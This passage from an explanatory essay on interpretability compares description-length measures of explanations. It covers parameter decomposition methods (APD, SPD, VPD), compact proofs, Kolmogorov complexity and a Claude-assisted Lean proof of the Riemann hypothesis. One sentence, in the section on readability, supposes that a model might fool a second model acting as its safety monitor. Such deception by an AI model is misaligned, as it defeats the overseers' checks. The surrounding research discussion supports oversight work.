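An SAE describes the results of a computation and leaves out the weights that carry it out. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, applied a similar count to the weights themselves. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the weights as a sum of components. Each component assigns a number to every weight in the network, and the aim is for any one input to need only a few components. The ideal description length for an input is the sum, over the components it needs, of

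log2 C + α × rank.

Here C is the number of components, and a component's rank is the number of rank-one matrices it contains, counted across all layers. The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the component, and the second adds α bits for each rank-one matrix.

For example, let C be 1,024 and α be 6. Two rank-one matrices that are always active together take 2 × (10 + 6) = 32 bits as separate components, but only 10 + 12 = 22 bits as one. On an input that needs only one of them, the merged component takes 22 bits instead of 16. If the two are needed equally often, merging them shortens the average description when more than about 55% of the inputs that need one also need the other.

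The value of α therefore determines how finely the method divides the network. If α is 0, the shortest description has a single component containing the whole network, the same empty explanation that scores perfectly on faithfulness and completeness. If α is very large, every component has rank one. The formula gives no reason to prefer any value in between.

Both counts change in jumps, so ordinary training can't minimise them directly. APD instead minimises three smoother quantities. The first is the difference between the real weights and the sum of the components. The second is the difference between the network's output and the output of the few components that seem to matter most for an input. The third is a penalty that tends to lower rank.

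Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network stored 40 features in a vector of ten numbers. APD found a component for each feature, and these components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 6% too small. Another network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, and APD recovered a component for each function. Some components also partly computed a second function, and this happened more often when the researchers spread the neurons over two layers.

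### Faithfulness when components can be switched off

A decomposition can add up to a network's exact weights and still have nothing to do with how the network works. For example, a lookup table could have one component for each training text, which produces the right output for that text alone, and a last component equal to the real weights minus all the others. These components add up to the exact weights, and any training text needs only one of them.

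To exclude such cases, these methods require that the output stay the same whether an input's unused components are on, off or partly on, in any combination. The lookup table fails this test because turning on the components for other texts ruins the output. Nobody can check every combination, so APD instead estimates each component's importance from gradients, which show the effect of very small changes and can be misleading about large ones.

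*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradients with random tests. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, so it also doesn't need to store a full copy of the network for every component, as APD does. A second network gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. The subcomponent therefore stays fully on when g is 1 and can take any strength from 0 to 1 when g is 0. A further penalty pushes every g towards 0, since otherwise the second network could set every g to 1.

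SPD recovered the known mechanisms in APD's main test networks and in two harder networks where APD failed. The researchers still had to know which subcomponents belonged together, because each subcomponent covers only one matrix in one layer.

Random tests seldom find the worst combination of subcomponents to switch off. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) found that decompositions trained only on random tests could do worse than chance when an optimiser chose what to switch off. The paper's method, VPD, therefore includes such an optimiser in training. The optimiser searches for the strengths of the supposedly unused subcomponents that damage the output most, and the decomposition is trained to withstand them. This resembles pessimal ablation in a compact proof, but the search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error, and a proof needs an upper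 bound.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, about 28 million of them in the 24 matrices they decomposed. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 remained in use. An average token needs 205 of these, or about 2%. Naming 205 out of 9,972 takes roughly 2,700 bits, counted the same way as for SAEs and excluding the numbers inside the subcomponents.

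The table gives the model's loss on new text, where a lower loss means better predictions. The last column gives the share of the original training that the model itself had completed when it reached that loss.

| What remains of the model | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each subcomponent at a random strength between g and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
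| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, the level a model reaches after only 12% of the training. The short description evidently omits much of what the model learned late in training, when each improvement in loss was small.

The decomposition also holds up only under a limited search for bad combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. The divergence was 0.83 after the optimiser had searched for 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most about 10.8.

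Part of this weakness may be unavoidable. Thousands of inactive mechanisms each add a little noise, which mostly cancels. An optimiser can keep the contributions that push one way and switch off the rest, recreating the worst case that loosened the short Max-of-K proofs. In their tests, the researchers therefore made the optimiser use one set of choices for a whole batch of texts, so that it had to find flaws common to many of them. They don't want complete robustness, since it would rule out explanations they consider valid, but they have no satisfactory answer to how much robustness is enough.

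Many of the subcomponents have recognisable roles. One pair directs attention to recent tokens in several attention heads at once, and removing the pair's interaction destroys that attention in all of them. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers raised the number available eightfold. They compared the subcomponents with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost as fast as the dictionary, a sign of feature splitting.

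With each method's usual training, VPD reached a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers also trained the transcoders on the model's final output, which VPD's training already uses. But those transcoders had learned to rely on particular conditions. Some raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when each received the original model's activations, but by about 3 when they received each other's output. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting.

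Training VPD again from a different random start gives rather different rank-one matrices. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each matrix with the most similar one from another run, the average cosine similarity was only 0.28, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Transcoders with their usual training were considerably more consistent. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

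### Short lists of weights and short computations

VPD lets researchers list the subcomponents involved in a particular prediction. After an opening angle bracket, the letter u, a comma and the letter v, the model gives a closing bracket a probability of about 55%. A graph of only 14 subcomponents still predicts the bracket when everything else is turned off, but it fails completely when an optimiser controls the rest. For a shorter version of the same text, a graph pruned to withstand an optimiser had 162 subcomponents. The 14-subcomponent graph identifies some important steps, but it is short partly because it omits most of what the prediction depends on.

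Even the longer graph shows only how strongly one subcomponent influences another. It is not an algorithm that someone could use to calculate the model's output without running the model. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that a short description of the weights used on an input is "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of the computation. In the modular addition network, for example, simple waves describe the neurons' weights, but Yip and colleagues needed an integral to explain what the ReLU layer did with them. A few rank-one matrices could likewise interact in a complicated way inside a nonlinear layer, and VPD's objective contains no term for that complexity.

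The count of 205 also leaves out the network that assigns the importances. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Leaving it out is reasonable if it is used only to find an explanation, just as the search for a good gap table isn't counted in the length of a compact proof. But someone who wants to know which subcomponents will matter on a new text has to run this network or repeat the search.

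### A definition that includes the reader

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a definition of an explanation's length that includes the work of making the pieces understandable. They represent a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, with a function in each box. The description length of an explanation is then

bits for the wiring + bits for the functions + bits for interpreting the functions.

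The first two terms, which they call representation complexity, depend only on the model and the chosen code. The third, interpretation complexity, also depends on what the reader already understands. They prove that the total is at least the length of the shortest description of the same explanation, so reducing the total lowers an upper bound on that length.

Faithfulness is a separate requirement: a reader must be able to reconstruct the function in each box from its explanation, to within a chosen error. If every reconstruction is exact, combining them reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. With small errors this is not guaranteed, because errors in one box can grow as they pass through the next, as the leftover noise in the Max-of-K proofs showed.

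A compressive refinement redraws the diagram without increasing representation complexity, while preserving what the model computes, exactly or within a set tolerance. For example, it might replace a box that holds a large matrix with several simpler boxes. The new diagram gives a shorter explanation only if it saves more bits of representation than its parts add in interpretation. If a refinement saves 300 bits of representation but its parts take 500 more bits to interpret, the explanation gets 200 bits longer.

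Since nobody can compute interpretation complexity automatically, Gauderis and colleagues look for a condition under which it can be ignored. They prove that every compressive refinement improves the explanation if the code never gives a shorter description to a model that is harder to interpret. The result depends almost entirely on this assumption, and the theorem doesn't provide a code with this property or a way to check whether a given code has it. They motivate the assumption with a conjecture that most of the important behaviour of a capable system is humanly understandable, although their proofs don't require the conjecture to be true.

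Rank alone is not such a code. In some VPD runs, one rank-one matrix seemed to perform two unrelated functions, depending on whether its input was strongly positive or strongly negative. Splitting it into two subcomponents would make each easier to understand but lengthen the list of subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on frequently used subcomponents to encourage such splits, but they say a general measure of a subcomponent's simplicity is still missing.

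### Smaller files and shorter explanations

The argument for that penalty concerns precision. Storing a number with b bits leaves an error proportional to 2^−b. Suppose that an error of size δ raises the loss in proportion to δ^n on each token where the subcomponent matters, and that it matters on N tokens. To keep the total damage below a fixed limit, b has to grow as

(1/n) × log2 N.

In the ordinary case, n is 2, so a subcomponent that matters four times as often needs one more bit for each of its numbers. This is the same rate as in the Bayesian information criterion.

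The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory extends that criterion to models such as neural networks, where some changes to the weights have much less effect. If the damage from rounding a weight grows with the fourth power of the rounding error, the number of bits needed to store that weight falls to a quarter of log2 N. If changing the weight has no effect, it needs no bits. The theory replaces half the number of parameters in the criterion's formula with the learning coefficient, which is usually lower. When the coefficient is low, the weights can be rounded heavily, so a short code can store them without much loss.

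Making a model file smaller doesn't necessarily help anyone understand the model. For example, storing weights in 8 bits instead of 32 shrinks the file by three-quarters but makes the algorithm no easier to understand. A low learning coefficient suggests that the network has some simple structure, but it doesn't identify that structure.

VPD reduces the part of the network that a person has to examine for one token to at most 3% of the numbers in the original matrices, but it doesn't shrink the file. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors with between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers in total, so the 9,972 in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the matrices they replace have about 28 million. The subcomponents also don't reproduce the weights exactly, and storing the small difference would take another full set of matrices.

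### Texts that nobody sampled

None of these description lengths comes with a guarantee about behaviour. The 93% for the GPT-2 SAE and the losses for VPD are averages over sampled text. The VPD model accepts up to 512 tokens, so there are about 10^2407 possible full-length inputs. A decomposition could leave out a mechanism that matters on one text in a billion and still score well, because the omission would barely change the averages.

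A proof could use the form of the subcomponents, since the Max-of-K proofs also worked with rank-one pieces and a remainder. But a proof for the language model would need a reason to treat many texts as a single case, and VPD assigns importances one text at a time. It would also have to bound the effect of nearly 9,800 unused subcomponents through four layers. Letting them take any strength, as a pessimal ablation would, can't give a useful bound on the texts in the 320-step test, because the optimiser found strengths that make the output worse than a uniform guess. A sound and useful bound would have to use the subcomponents' actual strengths.

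## Whether a shorter description is a better explanation

All the projects described so far score explanations by some kind of length, but they count different things and start from different baselines.

| Case | What is explained | What researchers count | What enforces faithfulness | Baseline without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of four numbers | Accuracy over all inputs | Operations to check a proof | Worst-case values for everything unexplained | 2^47 operations |
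| Modular addition | How closely a ReLU layer approximates an integral | Operations, as a growth rate | Worst-case error for each neuron's rectangle | About 228 million multiplications |
| Group composition | Accuracy over all pairs | Seconds to run a verifier | A bound on the distance from an idealised network | 2.20 seconds |
| Boolean circuit | 256 outputs, all TRUE | Bits for the explanation plus bits of surprise left | Extra bits for outputs it predicts badly | 256 bits |
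| ARC's estimators | A network's average output | Error at a given computing time | Comparison with the measured average | Random sampling |
| GPT-2's activations | One vector per token | Bits per token | Reconstruction error on sampled text | 5,376 bits |
| A language model's weights | Outputs on sampled text | Subcomponents needed per token | Switching off the unused ones, at random or with an optimiser | The whole network as one component |

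Comparing savings across rows says little about which explanation is better. The full explanation of the Boolean circuit is 11 times shorter than its baseline and the cubic proof is about four million times shorter, but that doesn't make the cubic proof's explanation better. Even for one task, the saving depends on the baseline. The same account of how a network finds the maximum saves a factor of 2^22 with four numbers and 2^119 with twenty, because brute force grows much faster than the proof. The claim worth testing is therefore that, of two equally faithful explanations of the same thing, the shorter contains more understanding.

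### The case for length

Philosophers of science made a similar claim long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Michael Friedman argued in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974) that science increases understanding by reducing the number of facts people have to accept without explanation. For example, several separate gas laws follow from the kinetic theory's assumption that gases consist of moving molecules.

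Counting facts is hard because anyone can join two laws with "and" and call them one. In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), Philip Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead. On his account, the best set of patterns is small, yields many conclusions, and is strict about what it allows. The strictness requirement counts against a pattern like "God wills it, so it happens", which yields every conclusion but would have yielded the opposite conclusions just as easily.

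Daniel Wilkenfeld made the connection with compression explicit in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), where he argued that understanding something means having a compact representation of it from which one can generate the information one needs.

Compact proofs fit these ideas well. Knowing that the Max-of-K network attends to a single token reduces the number of cases to check from 16,777,216 inputs to 178,816. In group composition, one margin holds for all 14,400 pairs. Compact proofs also meet Kitcher's requirement of strictness, because an explanation that would fit any network gives no useful bound on a particular one.

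Gross and his coauthors have called proof length an objective measure that avoids trivial gaming. Gross told Filan that he had tested the idea against extreme explanations. Under ablation tests, the entire network counts as a perfect explanation of itself. Counting the network's parts doesn't solve this, since someone could describe the whole computation as one part. A measure based on compressing the network's behaviour can also be gamed, because if a network always finds the maximum, "it computes the maximum" is short and correct but leaves out how. With proof length, using the entire network amounts to proof by brute force, and "it computes the maximum" is the statement that still needs proving.

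Resistance to gaming matters most when machines write the explanations. Gross gave the example of OpenAI using one GPT model to label the neurons of another. It is hard to say how far to trust those labels, but anyone can check a proof and measure its length, whoever or whatever wrote it.

Most of a proof's length has little to do with the main idea. Gross distinguished between explaining how a task can be done and explaining why a particular network does it that way. He said that "essentially all" of the length goes to error terms, which belong to the second explanation. In the group verifier, for example, most of the computation goes into comparing the idealised network with the real one. A much more elegant account of the idealised network could therefore leave the proof almost as long.

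### Choosing a language or proof system

An explanation's length in bits depends on the language. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice can change a string's Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A. Putting this interpreter in front of any B program turns it into an A program, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the interpreter's length. The same argument works with A and B swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

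If c is 10,000 bits, it changes the length of a million-bit description by at most 1%. But ARC's explanation of the Boolean circuit takes 23 bits, and its explanation of the smallest *AlgZoo* network takes about 40. For explanations this short, the theorem doesn't rule out that a change of language would reverse which one is shorter.

Fixing the language before looking at the network, and counting the bits for any new definitions, prevents cheating, but people can still disagree about which language to choose. Gauderis and colleagues accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computing power.

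Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare algorithms without describing them. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if exactly the same networks implement both, and they estimate this by comparing the networks' internal representations. To test the method, they hand-coded six transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two count them. They made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The method can show that two networks share an explanation without anyone choosing a language to describe it in, but it can't rank two explanations of the same network.

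Proof length depends more strongly on the proof system. In 1936, Kurt Gödel announced that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem has a proof of n steps in a stronger system but none of f(n) steps or fewer in the weaker one.

A self-referring sentence shows how much the length of a proof can depend on the system used. Let S be a consistent system of arithmetic, and consider the sentence "this sentence has no proof in S shorter than a trillion symbols". If S had a shorter proof, the sentence would be false, and S could also prove it false by checking that proof, so S would be inconsistent. The sentence is therefore true. S can prove it by checking every shorter candidate, but any proof in S has at least a trillion symbols. A stronger system that can prove S consistent can prove the sentence in perhaps a page.

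Gross and colleagues require a proof system in which checking time grows in proportion to proof length. This excludes Martin-Löf type theory, in which a single step can require the checker to run a program, so the brute-force proof could be very short and still take 141 trillion operations to check. They would accept such a system if the record of the check counted as the proof. They also accept ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

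This condition prevents anyone from shortening a proof by hiding work in the checker, but it doesn't prevent Gödel's speed-ups, because both a weak and a strong system can meet it. The best reply is that his examples were constructed to have long proofs, and nobody has shown that claims about a network's accuracy are like them. Gross and colleagues count the operations in a run of C, and that number is the same whichever system they use for the short argument Q.

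### Short descriptions and long computations

A description can be short without making anything easy to predict. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses, assuming certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Suppose a network's behaviour depends on a million such bits, generated from a 256-bit seed. The generator's code and the seed might take a few thousand bits. A researcher who didn't know the seed would find no pattern and would have to list all million bits. Learning the seed would let the researcher reproduce every bit, but only by running the generator.

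Other descriptions are short but take a very long time to run. Bennett's logical depth measures this as the shortest time in which any program close to the minimum length can print a string, where the user chooses how close. A string of coin tosses is shallow because the program that copies it out is fast. The output of a fast pseudorandom generator is shallow too. The weights of AlphaZero are probably deep, since the only very short description anyone knows is a program that repeats the training.

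The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that combines length and time:

Kt(x) = the minimum of [length of p in bits + log2(running time of p)],

where p ranges over the programs that print x. Doubling the running time adds only one bit.

Levin's score oddly favours brute force over the cubic proof for the Max-of-K programs. Both need the 266,240 bits of weights. Running time adds 47 bits to the score for brute force and 25 to the score for the cubic proof, so running four million times faster saves the cubic proof only 22 bits. That is less than three characters of code, and its program is longer than the five lines of brute force by far more than that. With twenty numbers, the difference in running time is worth only 119 bits, even though the cubic proof finishes in two minutes and brute force could never finish.

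Proof length has the opposite bias, since it counts every operation in full and almost ignores the size of the code. The weight given to code size relative to the number of operations has to depend on what someone wants to do with the explanation, because neither measure's weighting follows from the idea of understanding.

Gross told Filan that an explanation should compress the trace of the computation on every data point, not the network. An explanation can then be larger than the network and still be an improvement. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may contain a huge number of features, but if only a few are active on each token, there is less work per token. Similarly, Gross expects the language model DeepSeek-V3 to be easier to prove things about than its size suggests, because it has between 600 and 700 billion weights but uses only a fraction of them on each token. Brute force therefore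 takes about as much computation as it would for a model with 40 billion weights. A short list of active parts doesn't guarantee a simple computation, though, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues call the number of active parts only a proxy for simplicity.

### Facts without a pattern

Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 names, each with a random number from 0 to 1,023. Each number takes 10 bits, so a lookup table with the names in a fixed order takes 10,000 bits. By the counting argument in the first section, fewer than one in a million such tables can be shortened by more than 20 bits. If the network has 20,000 weights of 32 bits each, the table is 64 times shorter than the weights, and it almost certainly can't be shortened much further.

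The table fully explains what the network outputs. By Friedman's standard, it adds no understanding, because it still leaves 1,000 separate facts to accept. But there may be nothing more to understand about the numbers themselves, in which case the table should get the best possible score for an explanation of them.

How the network retrieves the numbers is a separate question, and the answer may be short and the same for every name. A proof that runs the network on all 1,000 names takes about 20 million multiplications. Gross's ideal proof, which goes over the weights once and the data once, would take roughly 21,000 steps. A good account of retrieval could therefore shorten the proof almost a thousandfold without reducing the table's 10,000 bits.

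Scoring an explanation against the shortest possible description, instead of against zero, would avoid penalising it for randomness in the facts. But it is hard to know whether the facts are random. If the numbers came from a formula that nobody has noticed, the 10,000-bit table would look just as irreducible.

### Finding the shortest description

No general method can determine whether a shorter description exists. Suppose a program could compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But this second program would itself be a description of that string, and it would be far shorter than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist. In practice, a description's length is only an upper bound on the shortest possible length.

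Given one proof, a computer could in principle find the shortest proof of the same statement by checking every shorter candidate. But the number of candidates doubles with each extra bit, so the search is impractical for all but tiny proofs.

A long proof may therefore reflect a poor search rather than a poor explanation, just as a vacuous bound is weak evidence against the account behind it. Gross answered from experience, telling Filan that whenever he got stuck while shortening a proof, he found he didn't understand what the network was doing at that point, as with the loose bound for modular addition. This is a useful guide to where to look, but one researcher's experience with a few small networks can't show that every long proof marks a gap in understanding.

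### Whether people can read it

The shortest description of anything looks random, because any remaining pattern would allow a shorter one. People explain things by naming them, repeating important points and giving examples, all of which add length. Past a certain point, shortening an explanation should therefore make it harder to read.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since it is input for an algorithm that estimates the network's behaviour. ARC limits the explanation's size instead of minimising it, and needs a separate rule to stop the explanation from simply containing the answer. On Wilkenfeld's account, an algorithm that could use such an explanation might count as understanding the network, but the researchers who ran it would not.

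Some of Gross's own plans depend on people understanding the proof. He suggested proving something fairly weak about a large model, such as that a second model classifies its outputs as safe. If the proof were compact enough, people could study it, perhaps with a program that translates it into more intuitive terms, and might learn whether the outputs look safe because they are safe or because the first model is fooling the second. An unreadable proof of the same length would establish only the weak statement.

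### Shortening the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much a proof can shrink without any change to the theorem. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. It came with a four-page note but no paper (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checkers had accepted it.

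People could be sure the proof was correct without being able to follow it. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that only one of its 175,188 files contained comments. The final argument made up 6.6% of the code, and the rest built up the mathematics it relied on. Volunteers using automated tools to remove unused code could cut at most about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled.

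Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then rewrote the proof with Claude and released two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines and comes with documentation and guides for human readers. Compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful server, while an ordinary 12-core machine can build the new version in one or two hours.

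None of these sources reports whether the shortening helped anyone better understand why the hypothesis is true. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) still described the proof as lacking a complete human explanation. Jay estimates from the line count that the compact edition would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this doesn't show that anyone has followed the argument. Rewriting on this scale may well have required some insight into how the proof fits together, but the edition meant for people is about four times as long as the shortest one.

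The example is stronger evidence about the search for short proofs. The length fell more than 200-fold within a week, so the original line count was a poor guide to how short a proof could be. Line counts also depend on the language. Lean belongs to the same broad family of systems as Martin-Löf type theory, so a short line can require a lot of checking. The count leaves out Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that the proof builds on. If Mathlib's maintainers added some of the proof's supporting theory to the library, the proof would get shorter even though no one had learned anything.

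People can understand a theorem even if its formal proof is long. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude used 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Andrew Wiles had already proved it in the 1990s, and specialists had studied his argument for decades.

### Virtues besides simplicity

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi treat simplicity as one of several properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They distinguish three kinds of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently, as the comparison between sparsity and description length for sparse autoencoders showed.

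Two of the other virtues they consider most important are fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation predicts observations that nobody used to construct it. The idea of being hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that a good explanation shouldn't be easy to adjust to fit whatever happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as a local maximum of

log(probability the explanation gives to the data) − complexity of the explanation,

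which means that no small edit improves the score.

Measured in bits, this score is the two-part description length with its sign reversed, so being hard to vary is less independent of simplicity than it sounds. A local maximum of the score can also be a poor explanation. For ARC's Boolean circuit, "the final gate is OR" is hard to vary by this definition because small additions use more bits than they save, even though the full explanation scores far better.

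Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how much better an explanation predicts several observations together than it predicts each one separately. For example, the explanation "the bits alternate, but the first could be 0 or 1" gives each bit in an alternating string of 1,000 a probability of one half, so encoding them separately takes 1,000 bits. Encoding them together takes only one bit, so the co-explanation score is 999 bits. Adding that the first bit is 0 improves the explanation, but it also makes every bit certain on its own, which reduces the score to zero. A high co-explanation score therefore can't be a goal in itself.

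Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs well on many of these virtues but poorly on unification, a related measure of how well an explanation connects different observations. A compact proof unifies millions of inputs, but only for one network and one task at a time. Gross told Filan that the networks for modular addition and group composition rely on essentially the same symmetry, and that finding it in the first led to the work on the second. A joint account of both should be shorter than two separate ones, but researchers score each proof separately, so this saving doesn't appear in any of their results.

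The paper also recommends looking for general laws about neural networks. The doubled phase in modular addition might be a modest example. A researcher could use such a law to decide what to look for, but would still have to check each network. As Gross pointed out, once the weights are known, a proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained.
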